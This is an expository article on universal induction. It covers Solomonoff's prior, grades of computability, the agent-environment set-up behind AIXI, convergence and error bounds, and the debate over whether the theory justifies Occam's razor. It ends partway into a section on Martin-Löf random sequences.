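# Universal induction over computable and limit-computable environments, and the Markovian special case of reinforcement learning

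## Prediction, action and grades of computability

Universal induction is a theory of how to learn from data when the learner knows almost nothing about the source. The learner gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Ray Solomonoff proposed this scheme for prediction in 1964. Around 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent that acts, which he named AIXI. No computer can run either exactly. They serve as ideals, and much of the research on them concerns how closely a real program could approximate them.

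In the prediction problem, an unknown probability distribution produces a sequence of symbols, one at a time. A predictor sees the symbols so far and assigns a probability to each possible next one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) suggests that any learning task fits this form, because whatever a computer can store is a string of bits. Classification, for example, fits if the sequence alternates between images and their labels, and the predictor has to predict what follows the newest image.

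Choosing actions is harder than predicting something the predictions don't affect, such as the weather, because actions change what the agent observes next. When a robot moves, for example, its camera shows a different scene. The agent must choose actions in an environment it does not know, and it sees only the consequences of the actions it took.

A learner can give positive weight to at most countably many hypotheses, but there are uncountably many probability distributions over infinite sequences, so the learner has to restrict which ones it considers. One option is to consider only distributions that programs can compute. There are only countably many programs, so this class is small enough to weigh, and it is still very large. Leike considers the restriction mild, since current physical theories are computable and no evidence points to an incomputable universe. Sterkenburg (2026), in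 *Solomonoff induction*, replies that it is still an assumption about the world, and one that is hard to evaluate. How strong the assumption is also depends on what "computable" means for a probability, which can be defined in several ways because a probability is a real number with possibly endless digits.

### Measures and semimeasures

A string is a finite sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet, here 0 and 1. Write $\epsilon$ for the empty string and $x0$ for the string $x$ followed by a 0. A measure $\mu$ gives each string $x$ the probability $\mu(x)$ that the infinite sequence starts with $x$. It satisfies

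$$\mu(\epsilon)=1, \qquad \mu(x)=\mu(x0)+\mu(x1).$$

A fair coin, for instance, gives every string of length $n$ probability $2^{-n}$. Prediction uses the conditional probability of the next symbol $a$ after $x$, $\mu(a\mid x)=\mu(xa)/\mu(x)$.

A semimeasure satisfies only the inequalities $\nu(\epsilon)\le 1$ and $\nu(x)\ge\nu(x0)+\nu(x1)$. The difference $\nu(x)-\nu(x0)-\nu(x1)$ is the probability that the sequence stops at $x$.

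Here is a small case. A program reads fair coin flips. If the first flip is 0, it prints 0 and from then on copies every further flip to its output. If the first flip is 1, it reads a second one. On a second 1 it loops forever and prints nothing. On a 0 it prints 1 and reads a third flip: a 0 makes it print zeros forever, and a 1 makes it fall silent. The probabilities that the output starts with each short string are:

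| String | $\epsilon$ | 0 | 1 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\nu$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |

The probabilities of the two one-bit strings sum to 3/4, so there is a 1/4 probability that no first symbol appears. The probabilities of the four two-bit strings sum to 5/8. After a 1, the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 0, and the remaining 1/2 is the probability that no second symbol appears.

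There is more than one way to turn a semimeasure back into a measure. Solomonoff's normalisation rescales the probabilities at every step and keeps their ratio, so in the example the first symbol is 0 with probability 2/3. Another method first discards every run that stops printing at some point, which leaves probability 1/2 for 0 and 1/8 for 1, and then rescales once, so the first symbol is 0 with probability 4/5. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare both methods for Solomonoff's prior and find that they also differ in computability.

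### Machines, halting and description length

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of rules and a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Alan Turing introduced these machines in work on the foundations of mathematics, and Alonzo Church named them in a 1937 review, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*. A universal machine takes the description of any other machine as part of its input and simulates that machine.

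Some programs halt and others run forever. The halting problem is to determine which, and no program solves it in every case. Suppose a program H did. Then one could write a program D that takes a program's text, uses H to find out whether that program halts when run on its own text, and does the opposite. D would then halt on its own text if and only if it did not halt on it, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

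It also explains why lost probability is hard to avoid. Sterkenburg points out that a program can list all machines, but no program can list exactly those that compute proper measures. Anyone who wants a class of hypotheses that a program can list therefore has to accept machines that stop producing output, and with them semimeasures. Some writers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the world ends. Sterkenburg finds this strained, since one could encode the end of the world as a symbol in the sequence, and regards semimeasures as mainly a formal necessity.

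The standard device is the monotone machine, which reads its input from one tape and prints its output on another, moving only forwards on both, and does its calculations on a separate work tape. Because it cannot go back on the output tape, what it has printed is final. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, adds that the machine waits if it reaches a blank input cell, so more input may bring more output. The program in the coin-flip example is a monotone machine. If a universal monotone machine receives the coin flips instead, the resulting semimeasure is Solomonoff's universal prior M. Terminology varies slightly, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that authors tend to write "prefix machine" when they care about the state at halting and "monotone machine" when they care about the output along the way.

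The description length $K(x)$, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and halts:

$$K(x)=\min\{|p| : U(p)=x\}.$$

Here $U$ is a universal machine on which no valid program is a prefix of another. A string of a million zeros has a short description, but most strings do not, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs are shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of length $n$ can be compressed by more than ten bits. The description length of a distribution is likewise the length of the shortest program that computes it.

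$K$ depends on the choice of $U$ only up to a constant, because one universal machine can simulate another with a fixed translation program. Sterkenburg warns against relying too much on this. The constant becomes negligible on average for long sequences, but for a particular string, two machines can be chosen to make their values of $K$ differ by any amount.

### The ladder of computability

A function $f$ from strings to real numbers is *finitely computable* if some program, given any string $x$, prints $f(x)$ exactly as a fraction and halts. A user who interrupts the program before it prints has no answer, even though it would eventually have produced one. The fair-coin measure is finitely computable.

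A coin that lands heads with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$ does not qualify, because $1/\sqrt{2}$ is irrational. Its measure is *estimable*, meaning that a program can take any positive error bound and halt with a value within that bound. If a user requests more and more digits and then stops, the last completed answer still has a known error bound.

For a *lower semicomputable* function, a program produces estimates that never decrease and that converge to $f(x)$, but it need not bound the remaining error. The classic example is the halting probability Omega, the probability that a machine fed with coin flips halts. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes a procedure that runs all programs in parallel and adds $2^{-n}$ to a total whenever a program of length $n$ halts. A user who stops early knows that the true value is at least the current total, but not how much larger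 it is, because that depends on programs that are still running.

A function is *upper semicomputable* if it can be approximated by computable estimates that never increase. $K$ is upper semicomputable because a search over all programs can keep the shortest one found so far that prints $x$, though a shorter one may still be running. A function that is both lower and upper semicomputable is estimable, because we can run both approximations until they differ by less than the desired error.

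It follows that a lower semicomputable measure is already estimable, as *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) makes explicit. The probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to 1, so rising lower bounds on the probabilities of 00, 01 and 10 give a falling upper bound on that of 11. Approximation from below adds something new only for semimeasures, where the total is uncertain. Every monotone machine fed with coin flips defines a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and, as Leike recounts, every such semimeasure comes from some monotone machine.

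The *limit-computable* functions form the highest grade. A program produces a sequence of estimates that converges to $f(x)$, but the estimates may go up and down, and the remaining error has no computable bound. Schmidhuber gives the example of deciding whether a machine, started on a string $p$, reads all of $p$ and then never requests another symbol. The program first outputs 0, changes its answer to 1 once the machine has read all of $p$, and changes it back to 0 if the machine requests more. The output eventually settles on the right answer, but a user who stops early has no guarantee that the current answer is correct. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) notes that both estimable and limit-computable functions can be approximated to arbitrary precision, but that the precision reached is unknown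 for limit-computable functions.

Prediction already reaches this top grade because it needs a ratio of two probabilities. Suppose the current lower bounds are 0.2 for $x$ and 0.1 for $x1$, so the estimated probability that the next symbol is 1 is 0.5. If the bound for $x$ rises to 0.4, the estimate drops to 0.25. If the bound for $x1$ then rises to 0.3, the estimate rises to 0.75. The estimate can therefore move in either direction even though both bounds only increase. Leike and Hutter prove that no computable method of approximation avoids this for Solomonoff's prior M, which is lower semicomputable but whose conditional probabilities are limit-computable and neither lower nor upper semicomputable.

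Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, treat limit-computability as the minimum for an ideal agent, since it is the highest grade that an ordinary program can approach. They compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any point for a preliminary answer. Sterkenburg objects that someone who must issue a forecast today needs a rule for when to stop. If the rule is computable, so is the resulting predictor, and no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence, since it fails on the one that always continues with the symbol it rates less likely. If the rule is not computable, nobody can follow it. The objection is sound, but it does not refute the requirement, because limit-computability means only that the estimates converge to the right value, not that anyone can tell when they have.

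The names for these grades differ so much between papers that the same word can mean two things:

| Term | Hutter | Leike and Hutter | Schmidhuber | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely computable | recursive, finitely computable | (no separate name) | recursive | within $\Delta_1$ |
| Estimable | estimable | computable | (no separate name) | $\Delta_1$ |
| Lower semicomputable | enumerable, lower semicomputable | lower semicomputable | enumerable | $\Sigma_1$ |
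| Upper semicomputable | co-enumerable, upper semicomputable | upper semicomputable | (no separate name) | $\Pi_1$ |
| Limit-computable | approximable, limit-computable | limit computable | approximable (numbers), describable (strings and functions), weakly decidable (yes-no questions) | $\Delta_2$ |

Young uses "enumerable" and "lower-semicomputable" interchangeably, and Sterkenburg shortens the latter to "semi-computable". "Computable" usually means estimable, but Wyeth and colleagues avoid using it in that sense because it is ambiguous.

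### The arithmetical hierarchy and the halting oracle

The last column of the table refers to the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts yes-no questions by the unbounded searches needed to state them. A $\Sigma_1$ (Sigma-1) question is about whether a checkable condition holds at some step, as in "does this program halt?" If the answer is yes, a search will eventually confirm it, but if the answer is no, the search never ends. A $\Pi_1$ (Pi-1) question is about whether such a condition holds at every step, as in "does this program run forever?" Questions that can be stated in both forms are $\Delta_1$ (Delta-1). A program can decide them by searching for a yes and a no in parallel.

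Questions at the next level nest one search inside another. "Does this program print infinitely many symbols?" is $\Pi_2$ because it asks whether, for every $n$, there is a step at which the $n$-th symbol appears. Its negation is $\Sigma_2$ because it asserts that there is an $n$ such that, for every step, the $n$-th symbol does not appear at that step. Questions that can be written in both forms are $\Delta_2$, and these are exactly the questions that a program can answer correctly in the limit. Each higher level adds one more alternation between "for every" and "there is". Leike and Hutter extend the levels to real-valued functions by asking whether $f(x)$ exceeds a given rational number $q$.

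The halting problem is solvable in the limit. Schmidhuber's procedure prints 0, simulates the program, and changes the 0 to a 1 if the program halts. Applying this to every program in a list gives an infinite sequence whose $n$-th symbol records whether the $n$-th program halts. A machine that can edit its output converges on this sequence and revises each symbol at most once, but no monotone machine can print it.

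A halting oracle is an imagined device that correctly answers whether any given program halts. With such an oracle, limit-computable functions become estimable. For the estimate at step $k$, we write a program that searches for a later estimate differing from it by more than $\varepsilon$, then ask the oracle whether that program halts. If it does, we repeat the test with a larger $k$. Since the estimates converge, the oracle eventually answers no, and the estimate at that step is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. More generally, by Post's theorem, a question is $\Sigma_{n}$ exactly if a search using an oracle for the level below can confirm its yes answers.

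Some natural objects are even less computable. The second repair of a semimeasure described above discards every run that stops printing, so it depends on whether a run prints infinitely many symbols, which is a $\Pi_2$ question. Leike and Hutter show that for some universal machines the version of M repaired this way is not limit-computable, meaning no ordinary program converges to it, but Solomonoff's step-by-step normalisation remains limit-computable.

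### The agent and its environment

In the action problem, an exchange between an agent and its environment replaces the single sequence. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The history $h_{<t}=a_1e_1\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ records all actions and percepts before step $t$. Leike gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and data packets, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose rewards may come from a human supervisor.

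A policy $\pi$ gives a probability $\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})$ to each action. An environment $\nu$ gives a probability $\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$ to each percept. The environment does not predict the actions but takes them as inputs, and the probability of a run of percepts is a product:

$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

No factor contains an action from a later step, so the future cannot influence the past. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes the deterministic case as two Turing machines with private work tapes, where each machine's output tape is the other's input tape. The grades of computability carry over. As before, if the conditional probabilities are lower semicomputable then so is their product, but the converse does not hold in general.

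The agent aims for a high expected sum of rewards. To keep that sum finite, Leike assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and multiplies the reward at step $t$ by a discount $\gamma_t$, where the discounts have a finite total. This objective determines the best policy only if the environment is known, because a policy that does well in one environment may do badly in another. Leike deliberately leaves open how to trade off performance across environments.

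The set-up also treats the agent and environment as strictly separate. Leike accepts this separation for a chess program but concedes that it is often false elsewhere, since a real agent is part of the world and the world computes it.

An environment is Markovian if the probabilities of the next percept depend only on the latest observation and action. The general theory does not assume that environments are Markovian.

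## Solomonoff's universal prior and why its predictions converge

Solomonoff's universal prior, M, assigns a probability to every finite string before any data arrive. If the data come from an estimable measure, M's predictions converge to that measure's probabilities, even if we don't know in advance which measure it is. The proof relies mainly on one inequality, which holds because M is a weighted sum of all the candidate measures.

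### Two definitions of M

By the first definition, $M(x)$ is the probability that a universal monotone machine $U$, fed with fair coin flips, prints a string beginning with $x$. To turn this into a formula, consider every input string $p$ such that $U$ has read exactly $p$ when it writes the last symbol of $x$. These are the minimal programs for $x$. The flips begin with $p$ with probability $2^{-|p|}$, and no minimal program is a prefix of another, so the probabilities add:

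$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-|p|}.$$

The star means that the output may continue after $x$. If $x$ had just three minimal programs, of 3, 5 and 5 bits, then $M(x)$ would be $1/8+1/32+1/32=3/16$. The shortest programs contribute most, so $M(x)$ is roughly $2^{-K(x)}$. Hutter warns against predicting with $2^{-K(x)}$ itself, because the convergence proof requires a semimeasure that satisfies the chain rule exactly, and $2^{-K(x)}$ meets neither condition.

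The second definition is a mixture. A program can list all lower semicomputable semimeasures $\nu_1,\nu_2,\dots$, with repetitions, because it can list all monotone machines. Give each a positive weight $w_i$, so that the weights are lower semicomputable and sum to at most 1, and add:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x).$$

Leonid Levin introduced this form around 1970 and showed that each of the two priors is at least a constant multiple of the other. In *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved the stronger result that the two constructions produce the same set of priors, apart from the value at the empty string.

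To get from coin flips to a mixture, look at how $U$ works. It reads a header $I(i)$ that identifies a machine $T_i$ and then runs $T_i$ on the rest of the input. Every program therefore splits into a header and a remainder, and the sum splits with it:

$$M(x)=\sum_i 2^{-|I(i)|}\sum_{p\,:\,T_i(p)=x*}2^{-|p|}.$$

The inner sum is the probability that $T_i$, fed coin flips, prints a string beginning with $x$. As $i$ varies, these inner sums are exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures. The factors $2^{-|I(i)|}$ are positive, and they sum to at most 1 because no header is a prefix of another, so M is a universal mixture.

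For the other direction, we start with a mixture $\xi$ and build a machine. If $\nu_i$ has weight 3/8, for example, we write 3/8 as 1/4 + 1/8 and give $T_i$ one two-bit header and one three-bit header. A standard coding theorem guarantees enough headers as long as the weights sum to at most 1. A machine that reads one of these headers and then runs the matching $T_i$ has exactly $\xi$ as its coin-flip prior. Universality requires that the machines in this construction include all machines. Sterkenburg (2017), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, points out that the original proof does not check this and gives an easy repair.

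### Dominance

Let $\nu$ be any lower semicomputable semimeasure and $w_\nu$ its weight in the mixture. No term of the sum is negative, so dropping all the others cannot make it larger:

$$M(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x)\;\ge\; w_\nu\,\nu(x)\qquad\text{for every string }x.$$

This property is called dominance, and that line proves it. The weight $w_\nu$ does not depend on $x$. Hutter chooses $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the description length of $\nu$. If $K(\nu)$ is 10 bits, then $M(x)$ is at least $\nu(x)/1024$, even for a string of a million symbols.

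Taking logarithms gives the inequality a meaning for forecasters. Suppose a forecaster who gave probability $q$ to the symbol that actually came pays a penalty of $-\log_2 q$ bits. The penalties over a whole string add up to $-\log_2$ of the probability that the forecaster gave to the string, so dominance becomes

$$-\log_2 M(x)\;\le\;-\log_2\nu(x)+K(\nu).$$

The regret of M relative to $\nu$ is at most $K(\nu)$ bits on every string. This bound needs no assumption about where the string came from, a point Sterkenburg stresses for mixtures in general.

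Some semimeasures dominate all the others without being universal mixtures. Wood and colleagues construct one by changing a dominant semimeasure so that 0 and 1 each have probability exactly 1/2 as the first symbol. M cannot have this property because some coin flips select a machine that never prints anything, which makes $M(0)+M(1)$ less than 1. The convergence proofs below use only dominance, so they also hold for the altered semimeasure.

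### Predicting a computable sequence

Suppose that the sequence $x_1x_2x_3\dots$ is the output of a program, as the binary digits of $\pi$ are. Let $Km$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print the whole sequence. Write $x_{<t}$ for the symbols before step $t$ and $x_{1:n}$ for the first $n$ symbols. The error at step $t$ is $1-M(x_t\mid x_{<t})$, the amount by which the probability of the correct symbol falls short of 1. Hutter bounds the squared errors in three lines:

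$$\begin{aligned}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1-M(x_t\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2&\le-\tfrac12\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln M(x_t\mid x_{<t})\\&=-\tfrac12\ln M(x_{1:n})\\&\le\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,Km.\end{aligned}$$

The first line applies the inequality $(1-a)^2\le-\frac12\ln a$, which holds for every $a$ between 0 and 1, to each step. The second line combines the sum of logarithms into the logarithm of a product of conditional probabilities, which equals the probability of the whole string. The third line follows from the coin-flip definition, because the shortest program for the sequence contributes at least $2^{-Km}$ to $M(x_{1:n})$ for every $n$.

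The right-hand side does not contain $n$, so the infinite sum has the same bound. A sum of infinitely many squares is finite only if the squares tend to zero, so the probability of the correct next symbol tends to 1.

The bound also limits the number of wrong guesses. Suppose someone always guesses the bit to which M gives the higher probability. A guess is wrong only if M gave the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, and each such step adds at least $\ln 2$ to $-\ln M(x_{1:n})$. That total never exceeds $Km\ln 2$, so there are at most $Km$ wrong guesses. If a 100-bit program produces the sequence, the guesser makes at most 100 mistakes, no matter how many bits they predict.

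The same reasoning applies to predictions about the whole future, where some standard Bayesian methods do badly. Suppose a learner doesn't know a coin's bias and spreads prior belief evenly over all values from 0 to 1. Each individual value then has prior probability zero, including the one for "always heads". Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence, so no evidence can raise that probability above zero. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this the zero prior problem. After 1,000 heads in a row, the learner is almost sure that the next flip will be heads but gives a further million heads a probability of only about 0.001.

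M does not have this problem. The probability it assigns to the first $n$ symbols of a computable sequence decreases with $n$ but never falls below a positive constant, as *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows for mixtures. This probability therefore converges to a positive limit, so the probability of the entire correct continuation given the first $n$ symbols tends to 1.

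### Predicting a random source

Now let the sequence come from an estimable measure $\mu$, such as a biased coin or a more complicated random process. The right prediction is then a probability, $\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})$. Write $\mathbf E$ for the average over sequences that $\mu$ generates. For binary sequences, Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf E\Bigl[\bigl(M(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\Bigr]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)+O(1),$$

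where $O(1)$ stands for a constant that depends on the reference machine.

The proof goes through the relative entropy, which is the expected extra logarithmic penalty at step $t$ for forecasting with M instead of $\mu$:

$$d_t=\sum_a\mu(a\mid x_{<t})\,\ln\frac{\mu(a\mid x_{<t})}{M(a\mid x_{<t})}.$$

For two symbols, the squared error is at most half of $d_t$, a fact known as Pinsker's inequality. If $\mu$ gives both symbols probability 0.5 while M gives 0.6 and 0.4, for instance, the squared error is 0.01 and half of $d_t$ is 0.0102. The inequality also holds if M's two probabilities sum to less than 1, because the missing probability only makes $d_t$ larger. The rest is a chain:

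$$\begin{aligned}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf E\Bigl[\bigl(M(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\Bigr]&\le\tfrac12\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf E[d_t]\\&=\tfrac12\,\mathbf E\left[\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{M(x_{1:n})}\right]\\&\le\tfrac12\ln\frac1{w_\mu}.\end{aligned}$$

The equality again combines the single-step logarithms into one for the whole string. The last line follows from dominance, since $M(x_{1:n})\ge w_\mu\,\mu(x_{1:n})$ implies that the ratio $\mu(x_{1:n})/M(x_{1:n})$ is at most $1/w_\mu$. Because $w_\mu$ equals $2^{-K(\mu)}$ up to a constant factor, the right-hand side becomes the bound in the theorem. The bound is finite, so the errors tend to zero with $\mu$-probability 1. This does not settle what happens on each individual Martin-Löf random sequence, meaning one that passes every computable test of randomness for $\mu$, or on sequences that are only partly regular.

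One fixed prior can converge to every estimable measure because its predictions depend on the past data, and different measures typically produce different data. After the data $x$, the weight of a hypothesis $\nu$ is $w_\nu\,\nu(x)/M(x)$, which grows when $\nu$ predicted the data better than the mixture did and shrinks when it predicted them worse.

Suppose that $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits, and ignore the constant. The expected sum of squared errors is then at most $50\ln 2$, about 34.7. Every step with an error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 3,466. The probability of more than ten times that many is below 10%.

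These steps can come at any time. Hutter corrects a textbook claim that the expected squared error must fall faster than $1/t$. Squared errors that equal $1/\sqrt t$ when $t$ is a cube and zero otherwise also have a finite sum. At step 1,000,000, which is a cube, the squared error would be 0.001, a thousand times larger than $1/t$. A user of M who has seen many good predictions therefore cannot conclude from the theorem that the next one will be good.

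A prediction's relative error can also be large when its absolute error is small. In another of Hutter's examples, a mixture contains two hypotheses about a rare symbol 1. The true one gives it probability $\frac12t^{-3}$ at step $t$ and the false one $\frac12t^{-2}$. The chance that a 1 never appears is 45% under the true hypothesis and 36% under the false one. If none appears, the data never rule out the false hypothesis. The mixture's probability for a 1 then tends to zero, as the true probability does, but the ratio of the mixture's probability to the true one grows in proportion to $t$. For an insurer pricing cover against a rare disaster, this ratio may matter more than the difference.

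These results assume that $\mu$ is in the class, but little is lost if the class contains only a close approximation to $\mu$. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* bounds the predictor's total relative entropy by $\ln(1/w_{\hat\mu})+c$ when the relative entropy between $\mu$ and some measure $\hat\mu$ in the class stays below a constant $c$. No such constant bound holds for a coin whose bias is an incomputable number, but the total after $n$ flips grows only like $\frac12\ln n$, which is about 7 for a million flips.

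### Mistakes compared with an informed predictor

If the source is random, even a predictor that uses the true $\mu$ makes mistakes, and may make infinitely many. The sensible question is how many more M makes. Let both predictors choose the guess with the lowest expected loss, where a loss lies between 0 and 1 and a plain mistake costs 1. Write $L_n^M$ and $L_n^\mu$ for their total expected losses over $n$ steps. Hutter proves that

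$$\sqrt{L_n^M}\;\le\;\sqrt{L_n^\mu}+\sqrt{2\ln(1/w_\mu)}.$$

With $K(\mu)=100$, the last term is about 11.8. If the informed predictor makes 10,000 mistakes in expectation, M makes at most about 12,500, which is 25% more. If the informed predictor makes a million, M makes at most about 1,024,000, which is 2.4% more. The excess grows only like the square root of the informed predictor's expected number of mistakes, so the two mistake rates converge. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* established this square-root relation for binary sequences.

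*Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extended the result to larger alphabets. Encoding each letter as a block of bits would not have been enough, because the predictor must predict the whole block before it receives the first bit.

Hutter also shows that bounds of this form cannot be improved in general, because some combinations of class, measure and weights attain them. No predictor can do at least as well as a Bayesian mixture in every environment of the class and strictly better in at least one. But many different mixtures have this property, so it does not help in choosing the weights.

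### The choice of reference machine

Like description length, $M$ depends on the choice of universal machine. If $U$ needs a header of $c$ bits to simulate $V$, then $M_U(x)\ge2^{-c}M_V(x)$ for every $x$. Switching from $V$ to $U$ therefore adds at most $c$ bits to the description length in the bounds, and each bit adds about 0.35 to the bound on the sum of squared errors.

The choice of universal machine hardly matters with unlimited data from an estimable measure, because both priors converge to the same probabilities. With limited data, its effect can be arbitrarily large. For example, a universal machine could run one chosen program after a single bit and require a thousand-bit header for everything else. Every theorem above still holds for its prior, but the bound for any source other than the chosen one rises by about 347. Young notes that a sufficiently poor machine makes the error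 bounds arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg adds that for any two of these priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge, although no estimable measure gives such sequences positive probability.

Young's paper, from August 2026, proves that averaging over all universal machines gives another Solomonoff prior, which belongs to a single universal machine. The average needs weights for the machines, and choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine, so averaging does not avoid the choice. Young also shows that when a predictor updates these weights on a growing dataset, its average excess error tends to zero, though the starting weights must still be chosen.

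*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) tries to derive the prior from four more basic principles: predictions should come from programs, choices should be consistent, the initial choice between programs should depend only on their length and on what is at stake, and new evidence should not change a choice it agrees with. The third is a principle of indifference, and its result depends on how the options are encoded. Suppose a box holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. A code that first separates fruit from vegetables gives the carrot probability 1/2 and each fruit 1/4, while a code with one letter for each item gives each of them 1/3. Sunehag and Hutter therefore allow only universal codes, whose probabilities agree up to a constant factor. This rules out the worst codes, but the constant still depends on the choice of machine, so that choice remains an assumption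 about which sources are likely.

### Does M justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. Solomonoff cited it in support of the coin-flip model, and Hutter describes M as combining it with Epicurus's principle of keeping every hypothesis that fits the data. All programs consistent with the data contribute to M, and shorter ones contribute more. M predicts well, which might suggest that the theory explains why simplicity is a good guide.

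Sterkenburg objects that the fair coin is not essential to M. If the input bits come from a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.9, a header of ten 1s has probability 0.35 and a header of three 0s has probability 0.001, so the longer program gets far more weight. Sterkenburg proves that this coin nevertheless yields the same set of priors as a fair coin when the universal machine varies. The same holds for any computable source of input bits that gives every header positive probability and every single infinite sequence probability zero. The preference for short programs therefore depends on how M is written down.

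A second argument for simplicity concerns the weights. The bounds improve as $w_\mu$ grows, and Hutter argues that $2^{-K(\nu)}$ is the best choice, essentially because no other lower semicomputable weighting can give any hypothesis more than a constant multiple of this weight, so none can improve the bounds by more than a constant. Sterkenburg calls this optimality "meaningless" because every universal mixture has it. Any such mixture contains the mixture with weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ as a member. Spreading that member's weight over all the hypotheses leaves the overall mixture's probabilities unchanged and gives each hypothesis at least a fixed multiple of $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

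Sterkenburg attributes M's reliability to dominance, and the derivations above support this. They require the true measure to have positive weight, but they don't require it to be simple. Description length appears in them only because the weights were chosen to depend on it. Each of these priors does favour short programs on some machine, but every predictor favours short descriptions in some code, so such a preference cannot distinguish good predictors from bad ones.

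The advocates' best reply is that the theory sets a target. Solomonoff called algorithmic probability a "gold standard" for induction systems, and one can approximate M by limiting how long each program may run, then improve the approximation by raising the limit. Sterkenburg answers that any computable predictor counts as such an approximation for a suitable machine, and that every approximation, being computable, loses M's universal reliability. Sterkenburg also cites a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Neth. Advocates respond to the objection that M is incomputable by pointing to approximations, and to the objection that it is arbitrary by pointing to convergence in the limit, but two approximations need not converge to the same predictions. The advocates' reply still gives researchers a reason to study M as an ideal, but it doesn't show that simple hypotheses are more often true.

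A more limited link between M and simplicity holds on every reference machine. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, consider statistical models with adjustable parameters, subject to some conditions on computability and smoothness. A Bayesian using such a model assigns the data a probability $Z_n$, averaged over all parameter values. Troiani and Murfet construct a monotone machine that approximates $Z_n$. It picks a region of the parameter space at random, keeps narrowing it, and at each step prints a sample from the model at the centre of the current region. The regions shrink fast enough that the machine's probability for any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of $Z_n$.

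By dominance, M gives the data at least a constant multiple of that probability. For independent samples $X^n$ from a suitable source it follows that

$$-\log M(X^n)\;\le\; nL_n+\lambda\log n+O(1),$$

up to a smaller term that only tightens the bound and a constant that stays bounded with high probability. Here $L_n$ is the average logarithmic loss of the best parameter value. The number $\lambda$, the learning coefficient, is half the number of parameters in ordinary models and can be smaller when many parameter values describe the same distribution. Between two models that fit equally well, the one with the smaller $\lambda$ gives the better bound. The reference machine affects only the constant, so this form of simplicity does not depend on it. But the proof works for any prior that dominates, which fits Sterkenburg's view of where the strength of M lies.

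## Predicting only part of a sequence, and individual sequences

Solomonoff's theorem guarantees convergence only with $\mu$-probability 1, where $\mu$ is the estimable measure that generates the data. If $\mu$ is a fair coin, every infinite sequence has probability zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular one. The theorem also requires an estimable measure for the whole sequence, and there may be none if only some of the symbols follow a rule. An agent's history can be like this, because it mixes percepts that follow a rule with actions the agent chooses freely.

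### Random sequences one at a time

Martin-Löf randomness says what it means for one sequence to look typical of $\mu$. Levin found an equivalent definition that uses M. A sequence $\omega$ is $\mu$-Martin-Löf random if there is a constant $c$ such that

$$M(\omega_{1:n})\le c\,\mu(\omega_{1:n})\qquad\text{for all }n.$$

Dominance gives the opposite inequality on every sequence, so M and $\mu$ stay within a constant factor of each other on a random sequence. The sequence of all zeros is not random for a fair coin, because $\mu(0^n)$ halves with every symbol while $M(0^n)$ stays above a positive constant. Hutter notes that a sequence is random for the fair coin exactly if no program substantially shorter than $n$ bits can print its first $n$ symbols. Random sequences satisfy the law of large numbers and pass every other computable test, and the set of all random sequences has probability 1.

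*On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) constructs a universal semimeasure that fails to converge on a Martin-Löf random sequence. A standard textbook's proof that M converges on all such sequences was wrong.

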